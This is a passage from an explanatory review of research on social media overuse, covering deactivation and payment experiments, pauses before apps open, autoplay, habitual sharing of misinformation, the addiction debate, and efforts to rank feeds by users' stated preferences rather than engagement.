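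|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student, after others get the same request | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participating students | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus. The first and last rows imply that the average TikTok user is $24 worse off using TikTok along with everyone else than on a campus without it, but would be another $55 worse off as the only one to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

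Habit doesn't explain this pattern well. Someone who mainly wanted to break a habit should be willing to leave alone for four weeks for little or no money, but about 90% of users wanted money to leave. Their answers changed sign only when everyone else would leave too. Among users who wanted the platform gone, fear of missing out was the most common main reason for still using it, given by 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. Fewer people mentioned addiction. The theory behind the experiment also works without assuming a self-control problem. People are unlikely to have bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex without thinking, yet in a separate survey, 44% of those who had bought such brands for themselves said they would prefer a world without any of them.

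Habit may still contribute. A person who finds it hard to stay off TikTok might demand more money to do so, which would push up the $55. Friends' messages are also cues, and some students may have expected quitting to be easier if the messages stopped.

The middle row of the table is harder to reconcile with fear of missing out. Students wanted $39 to leave TikTok even when many of their peers might have left. Together with the last row, this implies that they would enjoy using TikTok more if their fellow students were absent. Fear of missing out doesn't explain that, because it only makes being off the platform worse. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students might like the status of being among the few with access. Students may also have thought that TikTok was bad for their classmates and been willing to pay to spare them. The researchers ran the same experiment on map apps, which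 students valued even when everyone would lose them. This shows that the questions don't automatically produce negative answers, but it doesn't rule out concern for classmates, since few students are likely to have worried that Google Maps was harming their friends.

Students' stated preferences also differed from their monetary valuations. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, although 60% put a negative value on having it on campus. The pattern was reversed for Instagram, which 57% would prefer to live without and 46% valued negatively. Some of the difference may arise because the valuations concerned a four-week break on one campus, while the stated preferences concerned abolishing the platform. The samples were also selective, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to join the deactivation study. The evidence that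 many students feel trapped is strong, but the estimated share depends on which question is used to measure it.

### How people feel after quitting

If people use these platforms too much, cutting down might make them feel better. In *Digital Addiction*, the payment improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another). The limits improved it by 0.04, which could be due to chance. The improvements were mostly in concentration and distraction, with no clear change in happiness, depression or anxiety. Both the payment and the limits reduced signs of compulsive use, such as losing sleep because of phone use.

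The largest deactivation experiment took place before the 2020 American election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The team worked with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms but could not block the results. A randomly chosen 27% of users could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks, and the rest could earn $25 by staying off for the first week only.

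Quitting Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The effect of quitting Instagram was 0.041, but it wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested (adjusted p = 0.14). Among women aged 18 to 24, quitting Instagram improved the index by 0.111, but the researchers hadn't originally planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated.

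These numbers mainly measure the effect of switching apps rather than putting down the phone. People who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of theirs that way. Allcott and colleagues also studied only people who would deactivate for $25 a week, which leaves out the most attached users. Each participant quit while their friends stayed. If missing out makes people feel worse, as the student experiments suggest, the average user might feel better if everyone left together.

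Another difficulty is that participants may not keep to the limits a study sets. In 2018, Melissa Hunt and colleagues reported that students who limited their use of three platforms to 10 minutes each per day became less lonely. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes four newer studies of 873 young adults that found no benefit, but few participants kept to their limits. In the first three studies, participants started out using social media for nearly three hours a day, and the usual limit was 30 minutes. Of the 346 people with a limit who provided later data, only 10% kept to it for even a week. The fourth study allowed an hour a day and sent daily reminders, but more than half did not meet the target on any day.

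We can learn little from this about what would happen if people did use social media less. It does suggest that an unenforced limit chosen by someone else is a poor substitute for the kind in Phone Dashboard. Andrea Howard, senior author on the four studies, sees no reason to expect that people with little motivation to change would benefit from being asked to.

Reviews that pool many experiments also reach conflicting conclusions. *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a review that found giving up the platforms made people feel neither better nor worse. Ferguson's 2024 analysis of 27 experiments also found no overall effect. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed it in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* and reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that Ferguson had not considered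 how long the interventions lasted. They have a point, because it makes little sense to average a one-day break with a month off, but splitting old data by duration can also produce a pattern by chance.

*Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (2025), which followed young adults through a week without social media, found more favourable results. Depression, anxiety and insomnia fell, especially among people with problematic use, according to Psychiatric Times' *Can Social Media Detox Affect Mental Health?* (2026). But anyone who starts a break during a bad week is likely to feel better soon anyway, so it is hard to tell over such a short time how much of the improvement came from the break. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics is running a larger test in 23 countries during 2026, in which a planned sample of more than 8,000 people reduce their use for two weeks.

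### When the measures disagree

A critic who wants to show that a platform harms its users can choose among several measures, and so can the platform's defender.

| Measure | What it values | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | All of a person's use, while others stay | The cost that users impose on people who leave |
| Payment for everyone to quit | The platform's presence in a community | Ties to people outside that community |
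| Demand for limits | The excess use that people foresee | Excess use they don't foresee |
| Stated ideal use | What people endorse when asked | Whether they would give anything up for it |
| Wellbeing after quitting | Mood and concentration | Other things people care about, such as staying informed |

Some of the findings only appear to disagree. The loss of $4.62 over three weeks, equivalent to about $6 over four, is far below the $47 or $55 that students wanted for leaving on their own, because it covers only the minutes people would rather not have spent. The larger sums cover all of their use, which people can value even if they wish they used less.

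It's harder to reconcile the payment people ask for with how they feel. In an earlier experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and others, the median user wanted about $100 to give up Facebook, yet people who left it for four weeks reported wellbeing 0.09 standard deviations higher. Users may have overestimated how much they would miss it, or they may equally have been right that they would miss news and invitations, which three or seven questions about mood don't cover. The experiments can't show which explanation is correct, and the wellbeing effects are small enough that modest benefits of another kind could outweigh them.

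Regret is also limited as evidence, because people can express it without giving anything up. In the first survey for *Digital Addiction*, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Almost all of the rest said they used them too much and would ideally cut their use by a third, or about a fifth when averaged across all participants. Such statements are more convincing when the people who make them then pay for a limit.

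Most of these measures probably miss people who never consider stopping. Such people don't ask for a limit, may report no regret, and can predict their use accurately if they scroll for the same two hours every day. But they may still cut back when paid to. At $2.50 an hour, participants gave up 39% of their time on the six apps, so much of that time can't have been worth much to them, whether or not they had ever wanted to avoid it.

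## Turning off autoplay and adding a pause before an app opens

Someone who has decided to watch another episode will press a button to start it. If people watch less when autoplay is turned off, some of their earlier viewing probably wasn't deliberate. Several experiments rely on this reasoning. They change one feature of a service without changing its content and measure the effect on behaviour. They usually add friction, a small effort or delay that should hardly affect a considered choice but can interrupt an automatic one.

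### Netflix without autoplay

By default, Netflix starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. Schaffner and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested the effects of this feature in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024). They randomly assigned 38 people to turn autoplay off and 38 to leave it on. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and paid each one $35. All were Americans who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. The researchers used viewing records that participants requested from Netflix to compare their viewing during the experiment, which lasted 10 to 17 days, with their viewing over the previous six months.

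Turning autoplay off shortened the average session, initially about 56 minutes, by 17.6 minutes relative to the control group (p = 0.013). People also took 24 seconds longer between episodes. Daily viewing rose in both groups, perhaps because taking part in a study about Netflix made people think of Netflix, but it rose 21 minutes less without autoplay. The session result is easier to interpret because sessions stayed about the same length in the control group and got shorter in the group without autoplay.

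Netflix's records show what it played, even if nobody was watching. Six participants mentioned using Netflix to relax or fall asleep, and one put on *Pup Academy* for the dog. With autoplay on, episodes keep playing after the viewer falls asleep, so some of the 17.6 minutes may have gone unwatched. The p-value is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from a comparison with 164 earlier periods of the same length that overlap. Six months contains only about 16 separate periods of 11 days.

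The participants hadn't signed up to watch less, which is a strength of the study. Before the experiment, 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, some because they didn't want to get up and find the remote. About a third planned to keep it off. One of them had noticed, when reaching for the remote a third time, that they must be on their third episode. People who have tried both settings and prefer autoplay can fairly say they chose it, although one simply liked "putting things back like they were".

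Netflix could measure the average effect of autoplay far more precisely with an experiment like the one on its recommendations. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) analyses that 60-day experiment, which covered 8,559,252 subscribers.

### A pause before the app opens

The app one sec intervenes earlier, when users try to open an app they have chosen to open less. A pop-up makes them wait briefly, asks them to think about it and offers to cancel. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, users cancelled 36% of their attempts to open these apps, and by the end they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week.

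These two effects combine. If 100 attempts in the first week fall to 63, and users still cancel 36% of those, about 40 attempts end with the app open. The researchers put the total reduction at 57%, which would leave 43. From these figures, they seem to count every first-week attempt as a visit that would have happened without the pause. The study had no control group, so it can't show how many of these visits people would have given up anyway.

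Some users probably would have cut down without the app, because people are likely to install one when their phone use is bothering them most, and unusually high use tends to fall back. The sample may also leave out people who disliked the pause, since one sec only collects study data from users who opt in and complete surveys at the start and end. The researchers also had an interest in the result. Riedel makes the app, as TIME reported, and Grüning is its lead scientist.

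A Danish regulator ran a better test with the same app. For the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), 269 people aged 13 to 17 let the app record their social media use for two weeks. The authority then randomly assigned them to one of three prompts for four weeks:

- **Waiting:** a six-second delay every time they opened social media. Daily use fell by 36%.
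- **Planning:** a request, at every opening, to enter how long they meant to stay, with a reminder if they stayed longer. Daily use fell by 31%.
- **Reflection:** questions about their reasons and feelings at every fifth opening. Daily use hardly changed.

These results compare each group's use with its own first two weeks, and every group got some kind of prompt. But if use had fallen because of the season, or because the teenagers knew it was being recorded, it should have fallen in the reflection group too. The trial provides less evidence about reflection itself, because that prompt appeared only a fifth as often as the others.

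Teenagers in the waiting group opened social media 59% less often, but their average session became 40% longer. Counting openings can therefore overstate a pause's effect, and in Grüning and colleagues' study, time spent probably fell by less than the 57% drop in openings.

### Is it habit?

A fixed wait before each visit gives people a reason to visit less often and stay longer, just as a delivery charge encourages fewer and larger orders. A teenager who thought carefully about every visit might respond this way. But combining visits doesn't explain why total time fell by more than a third.

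The wait also takes very little time for an effect of this size. The Danish teenagers opened social media about 35 times a day at age 13 and 82 times at 17. At 60 openings, a six-second wait adds up to six minutes a day. The payment of $2.50 an hour in *Digital Addiction* cut adults' use by 39%. At that rate, six minutes are worth 25 cents, while the payment put a price of about $6.38 a day on the adults' usual 153 minutes. The wait had a similar effect at roughly a twenty-fifth of the cost. These were different people using different apps, and teenagers may dislike waiting more than the lost time suggests, but they would have to dislike it about 25 times as much to close that gap.

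Grüning and colleagues compared different versions of the pop-up in an online experiment in which 500 people watched viral videos. The option to cancel reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced it, but the message asking people to deliberate had no effect. Annoyance is a poor explanation for the cancel button's effect, because the button adds no waiting time. If the pause worked by annoying people, as a review cited in *Before You Scroll Again* might suggest, the delay should have had the strongest effect. That review found that apps which lock people out work better than notifications, and that users often find the lockouts frustrating. The prominent cancel button may, however, have hinted at what the researchers hoped people would do.

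The Danish teenagers were as satisfied with social media at the end as at the beginning. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* describes another field study of one sec in which users reported no notable frustration. These findings don't rule out annoyance as the reason the pause works, but they make interruption the better explanation. People can apparently reconsider during a pause without a message prompting them to.

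Novelty is harder to rule out. The reductions in Denmark appeared at once and held for four weeks, and users of one sec made fewer attempts to open apps as the weeks went on, when one would expect a novelty effect to fade. But in *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, which used gentler features built into iPhones, people's old pattern of use began to return after a few days. Six weeks is also short compared with how long a phone habit can last, and people might learn to dismiss the pop-up automatically, as most of us have with cookie notices.

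Self-selection could explain much of the result among one sec's own customers, but hardly any of the Netflix result. *Mindless Entry or Timeless Engagement?*, a registered four-week trial, randomly assigns new users of one sec to different treatments or a control group. This design can show how much people cut down after just deciding to install the app.

Even if interruption is the right explanation, the two kinds of experiment don't provide equal evidence of habit. A viewer who lets autoplay run can keep watching through inattention alone, without making any response that could be habitual. Opening an app, however, is an action that people often perform on cue. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a preprint about the Danish trial, reports that the teenagers abandoned more attempts to open apps and also made fewer attempts. Stopping to think during the pause could explain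 the abandoned attempts but not the drop in attempts, because the pause appears only after an attempt has begun. The drop could mean that the link between cue and response was weakening, or that the teenagers remembered the wait and decided not to bother.

### Scrolling that people barely remember

Infinite scroll has had less direct testing, and Schaffner and colleagues suggest it for later research. In the closest experiment, *I Don't Even Remember What I Read* (2022), Amanda Baughan and colleagues gave 43 American Twitter users a custom version of the service, called Chirp, for a month. In response to occasional prompts in the app, 42% agreed at least once that they were using it without really paying attention. The researchers describe this state as normative dissociation, an everyday absorption, like daydreaming, in which people lose some self-awareness and sense of control.

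Some participants found the absorption a pleasant break, while others slipped into it, took in nothing and felt they had wasted their time. Chirp could sort posts into lists, mark posts a person had already read, show usage statistics and ask whether to continue after a set time. These features reduced dissociation, and the first two gave people something like an endpoint. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of infinite scroll, because lists also change which posts people see.

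Dissociation makes it harder to learn what people wanted. Someone who can't remember the last ten minutes may not have been going against a decision to stop, and also can't reliably report whether the posts were any good.

Whether people mind autoplay and recommendations probably depends on why they opened the app. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American users, who mainly said that autoplay and recommendations weakened their sense of control, while search and playlists supported it. In 13 design sessions, people preferred versions that gave them more control when they had a specific intention. The same feed might therefore frustrate someone who came to read a friend's message but suit someone who came to be distracted. SwitchTube, an experimental version of YouTube, lets people switch recommendations on or off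 during use to suit their purpose.

### Sharing false news without thinking

A habit of sharing can affect other people, not only the user. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, showed Facebook users 16 news headlines with a simulated share button under each. They measured habit mainly by asking people how far they shared news "automatically" or "without thinking". In the first of four studies, with 200 people, they estimated that strongly habitual sharers would share 43% of true headlines and 38% of false ones, compared with about 15% and 6% for people with weak habits. The 15% of participants with the strongest habits were responsible for 37% of the shares of false headlines.

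In another study, people with strong sharing habits shared 16% of headlines that went against their own politics, compared with 3% for people with weak habits. Habit can explain this difference more easily than partisanship can, because people who share automatically pay less attention to what a headline says.

Clearer Thinking's *Report #12* (2025), from a group that checks psychology papers, found serious problems in the second study and many of the same ones in the first and third. The first study's figures for people with weak habits are predictions for a habit score of 0.79, which no participant could have because the scale starts at 1. More worryingly, the researchers recruited participants in these three studies from an online marketplace and didn't check whether they were paying attention. Someone clicking at random would share true and false headlines equally and get an above-average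 habit score, because most people's scores are low. Careless participants could therefore produce some of the main result. Ceylan replied that later studies with attention checks gave comparable results.

In the second study, half of the 839 participants were asked to rate each headline's accuracy before deciding what to share. Ceylan and colleagues concluded that thinking about accuracy doesn't deter habitual sharers, but their graph shows these people sharing 30% of false headlines without the ratings and 22% with them. Clearer Thinking tested habitual sharers separately and found no significant effect, but the group had only 134 people, too few to settle the matter.

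The fourth study had fewer problems and is the most interesting because it tried to create habits. The researchers had 601 people practise on 80 headlines. One group earned points towards a $20 lottery prize for sharing true headlines and not sharing false ones. A second group earned points for doing the opposite, and a third earned none. Everyone then saw 16 new headlines, knowing they could no longer earn points.

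| Rewards during practice | True headlines shared afterwards | False headlines shared afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 66% | 24% |
| None | 40% | 24% |
| For misinformation | 54% | 33% |

Rewarding accuracy improved the mix only because people shared more true headlines. They shared false ones just as often as people who had no training. A platform might welcome this, since total sharing went up. All three groups said afterwards that sharing accurate information was highly important to them, so the rewards had changed people's behaviour but not their stated goals.

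We would expect this result from a habit, but participants were tested straight after the practice. They may still have been following a rule they had just learned, and the rewarded groups had also received feedback on 80 headlines, which could have made them better at spotting false ones. A test a week later would be more convincing. The study does show that people quickly adjust what they share to what earns a reward. On Facebook, the reward is other people's attention, which a false story can attract as well as a true one.

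### The dispute over "addiction"

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, two of the researchers behind the sharing studies, object to calling most heavy use an addiction. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), they surveyed adult American Instagram users. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only about 2% reported enough symptoms, such as distress when unable to use it, to be at risk of addiction. In a second study, people who had thought about their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed themselves more.

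Their concern is partly practical. Someone who believes they have an illness rather than a bad habit may not try turning off notifications, moving the app to another screen or adding a pause, because they expect these steps to fail.

Psychiatrists who defend the word "addiction" usually define it more broadly. Anna Lembke, who treats addiction at Stanford, defines it in *Dopamine Nation* (2021) as compulsive consumption that continues despite harm, and includes behaviour as well as drugs. On this view, a low rate of symptoms doesn't make the problem small. If 2% of 100 million users are at risk, that is two million people, and a survey of adults is weak evidence about 13-year-olds.

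Some evidence suggests that addiction scores capture something that screen time misses. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Young consumers and social media*, a survey of 3,445 people aged 8 to 25, found that higher addiction scores went with markedly lower wellbeing, while the link with time spent was less clear. The link with addiction scores is partly circular, because addiction questionnaires tend to ask about distress and neglected activities, which are themselves signs of low wellbeing. Unhappy people may also turn to their phones for relief.

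The better reply to Anderson and Wood is that people who feel less in control may be judging themselves more accurately. Nearly all of the Netflix viewers felt in control, yet changing a default shortened their sessions. People who doubt their self-control also have a reason to protect themselves, such as by setting time limits. To find out whether the label does harm, researchers would have to measure both how people feel and what they do after hearing it.

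Some of the disagreement over the words "addiction" and "habit" is about who is responsible. "Addiction" suggests a dangerous product, which is one reason campaigners and regulators like the word, while "habit" can sound like the user's own fault. But Ceylan and colleagues argue that explaining the behaviour as habit places the cause in the rewards and cues a platform provides. An official who wants a company to remove autoplay could use that argument without diagnosing anyone. Economists already use "addiction" more loosely, as in the title of *Digital Addiction*.

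The Danish trial gives some support to Anderson and Wood's practical point. In the planning group, where teenagers only had to say how long they meant to stay, those with high addiction scores cut their use by 38%, compared with 23% for those with low scores. Some of them may still have been addicted, since smokers also smoke less when cigarettes are harder to get. But for most teenagers with high scores, a small interruption seems worth trying before anything more drastic, though the group averages could hide a few for whom it made no difference.

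## Ranking a feed by what users say they want

Adding a pause before an app opens does not change the feed. A company could instead rank the feed less by what people do and more by what they say they want. Engagement might already reflect what people would say they want, in which case the change would make little difference.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a difference on Twitter in February 2023. For the study, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts they followed. Participants then went through all of these tweets in random order and said which emotions the author of each one expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether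 they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also rated its leaning, its hostility to the author's opponents, and how they felt about each side after reading it.

Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in any order, so using the newest tweets as a baseline shows what the ranking adds. The differences below are in standard deviations.

| Top-ranked tweets compared with the newest | All tweets | Political tweets |
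|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The top-ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 for each), and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents. They also made readers slightly happier, so the ranking favoured emotional tweets in general, though angry ones most.

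People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so engagement did carry some information about what they wanted. For politics, though, ranking by engagement selected tweets they wanted less. Twitter's own experiments had still found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed. We would expect this pattern if the ranking exploited quick reactions, but the audit didn't observe how much thought people give to tweets while scrolling. Another possible explanation is that people have less patience with political tweets from accounts they don't follow, which the ranked feed could include.

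Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten of about twenty, breaking ties at random. These tweets were less angry, sad and anxious than the engagement-ranked ones, and they made readers happier. Some of this was bound to happen, because the same people supplied the preferences and judged the results, and few people say they want more tweets like one that has just annoyed them.

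The simulated feed also had a drawback. It was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Milli and colleagues contrast this with work by Agan and others on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, giving people time to think won't remove the bias.

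There may be a simple remedy. Users had only three possible answers, so many tweets tied. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets less hostile to the other side, hostile content fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side. The tie-breaker adds a goal that users didn't ask for, but it only affects the order of tweets they had rated equally. The pool of tweets was also very small, and half of it had been selected for engagement. Readers might welcome civil tweets from their opponents if a platform could find them.

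A later audit suggests that thoughtless signals may not be the only cause. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values 715 American users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), while the values the ranking promoted tended not to (−0.15). Users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. Their replies matched much less, and among Democrats went slightly against them, probably because people reply in order to argue.

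Replying takes more effort than liking, so effort is a poor guide to approval. However, the evidence on replies is thin. Epstein and colleagues had 961 labelled acts of engagement from 149 people. If 6.8% of these were replies, the same share as in their general engagement data, there were about 65. People can also want to see posts that offend their values, if only to reply to them.

### The paternity scandal and the personal finance tips

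Milli and colleagues could only simulate their alternative feed. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, gave people real recommendations. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and trained models to predict both answers. Another 6,488 people then said how likely they were to read 42 of the articles now or save them for later. Each of them then received one of the remaining ten articles: the one the models predicted they would "actually" most want to read, the one they would "ideally" most want to read, or a random one.

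The first kind of recommendation was more often an article about a salacious paternity scandal, and the second was more often one with personal finance tips. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models chose different articles.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article over a random one | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
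| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, so the later ratings don't come only from people who wanted to read it.

The fall from 52% to 40% is a loss of nearly a quarter of the clicks. In return, a company would gain some goodwill and an extra 35 cents a month that people said they would pay for a hypothetical service. The benefit to readers is also uncertain. People who think they ought to read about pensions will probably say that doing so was time well spent, and they enjoyed it less.

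Khambatta and colleagues asked people what they actually wanted instead of watching what they did, so the experiment compared two stated preferences rather than behaviour with reflection. In a check on the first group, the two articles the models recommended differed by 15 points out of 100 in how much people ideally wanted to read them, but by only 4 in how much they actually wanted to. A platform with years of someone's behaviour could surely find an article much more tempting than personal finance tips, and might lose more clicks by withholding it.

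### Adding other signals to the score

Large platforms already use some alternatives to engagement. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with people from seven of them, five of which were using surveys about individual posts. A simplified score with these signals added looks like this:

score = Σ (weight × probability of each action) + aS + bQ − cN

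- **S** is the predicted chance that the user would give a favourable answer in a survey, for example that a post was worth their time.
- **Q** is a quality rating, which is the same for every viewer. It might come from paid raters, from software trained on their ratings, or from a rule that penalises copied videos.
- **N** is the predicted chance that the user would press "not interested" or a similar button.

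Companies usually use delayed feedback, such as whether people are still visiting months later, to choose the weights in the ranking formula rather than as a term in it. They try different weights on different groups of users and wait for the results.

S has to be a prediction because users answer surveys about very few of the videos they watch. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta makes this prediction for short videos on Facebook. Each day, Meta asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It reduces the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them, mainly from forecasts that the ranking system already makes about the viewer's behaviour. The model can then estimate the answer for any viewer and video. When it identifies a video as a match, it is right 63%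 of the time, compared with 48% for Meta's earlier rules of thumb.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues give an exact rule from another Meta system. They asked viewers how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. If the predicted chance of a positive answer, p, is above 0.76, the video's score gets a fixed bonus. If p is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − p), where β sets the size of the penalty, so a video with p = 0.18 loses 0.2β. Between those thresholds the score stays the same, which keeps uncertain predictions from affecting the ranking.

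Uncertainty favours engagement even without such a band. One platform at the workshop said its survey predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's real answers. Take the two invented videos from earlier, A (45 seconds watched, 30% call it worthwhile) and B (25 seconds, 70%), which tied when a company valued a viewer's approval at 50 seconds of watching. Now suppose the company's model is too imprecise to separate them that well, and predicts 45% for A and 55% for B. If approval is worth v seconds, the scores are 45 + 0.45v and 25 + 0.55v, which tie when v is 200. A company that values approval at 100 seconds would show B if it knew the true percentages, but with these predictions it shows A.

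### Whether people come back

YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy or like tabloid journalism. Three weeks later people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Facebook ran roughly the reverse experiment, leaving several quality ratings out of the ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected both examples, say that companies typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, a test YouTube's change would have failed.

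The case for surveys is less clear. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention (people continuing to come back), but others didn't. The participants knew of no clear public evidence. Meta has since reported a test on more than 10 million people in which its interest survey improved retention and raised total engagement by 5.2%. High survey ratings also rose by 5.4%, but that is expected when a model is trained to predict answers to the same survey.

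Bakhshi and colleagues found much smaller gains in a 14-day test of their return question. Visits per user rose by 0.03%, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%, and reports of offensive or otherwise unwanted content also fell. The researchers say their results don't establish any longer-term value to users.

Their comparison of survey questions should worry anyone who hopes that commercial incentives will lead companies to reflective preferences. Without surveys, their model correctly predicted whether someone would return the next day 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, but adding "Was this video worth your time?" made no difference. A company that chooses its survey by this test will drop the question about whether the time was worthwhile and keep the one about coming back. People who open an app out of habit can truthfully say that they are very likely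 to return, and wish they weren't. (The interest question also failed this test, yet Meta's larger experiment found it useful for ranking, so the test may be too narrow.)

### What is wrong with asking

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, a 2026 proposal for combining surveys with behaviour, treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of users' "true satisfaction". This is too generous, because people may give the answer they would like to be true, and their answer depends on the question. Workshop participants had found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" can get quite different responses. They also had trouble getting anything other than a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales. YouTube dealt with this by making most of the answer options superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding".

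A feed can be bad even when it is built from users' sincere answers. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), interviews drew out preferences that people hadn't thought to write down, and participants approved the resulting descriptions. But they didn't prefer feeds built from those descriptions to simpler feeds. The interviews had apparently established what people wanted but not what mattered most to them, which a ranking depends on.

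Most people also never use the controls that companies give them. At most platforms in the workshop, only a few percent of users did anything beyond choosing whom to follow. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a court case, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn that setting on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Few of these people probably had a firm view about like counts. The European Commission's demand that TikTok give weight to explicit preferences will therefore achieve little if users must search for a setting to express them.

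Random surveys reach users who would never open a settings menu, but many people skip them. Bakhshi and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, based on characteristics such as age, region and activity. Weighting can't recover the opinion of someone who was too absorbed to answer. Such people are likely to be common in long, drifting sessions, when survey answers would be most useful as a check on watch time.

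Users can also manipulate these signals. Some report or block posts to damage an opponent, and platforms respond by capping the effect of reports or giving less weight to users who abuse them. Surveys are harder for users to rig because they can't choose when they get one. But the company can choose the question, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform could search for an innocuous wording that happens to justify demoting controversial content. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its other measures of misinformation. Choosing the question that way may have been sensible for reducing misinformation, but it makes the survey a poor record of what users want.

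### Re-ranking live feeds

Researchers outside the companies can now rearrange real feeds with browser extensions. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this for 1,256 X users in a ten-day experiment, described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). For the last seven days, a language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them down some people's feeds and added more to others'. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer also reduced anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. The researchers detected no change in likes, reposts or time spent.

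*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 American election. One promoted posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value, and another added news from credible sources. Together, the five reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so a company can't assume that its current ranking maximises the time people spend.

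Users rated their experience slightly worse under the new rankings, mainly because of the added news and the posts chosen to challenge political stereotypes. Their wellbeing didn't change. By contrast, people wanted the tweets in Milli and colleagues' simulated feed, but the feed did little to change how they felt about their political opponents.

Neither experiment ranked posts by what participants said they wanted. The researchers chose the ranking goal and mostly measured political attitudes, emotions and use, so the results are little evidence of whether people would endorse their scrolling on reflection. The finding closest to the question of deliberation is that 74% of participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment noticed no effect on their experience of X. Their feelings about the other party could evidently shift without them making any decision about the feed, though they may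 have thought carefully about the posts they read.

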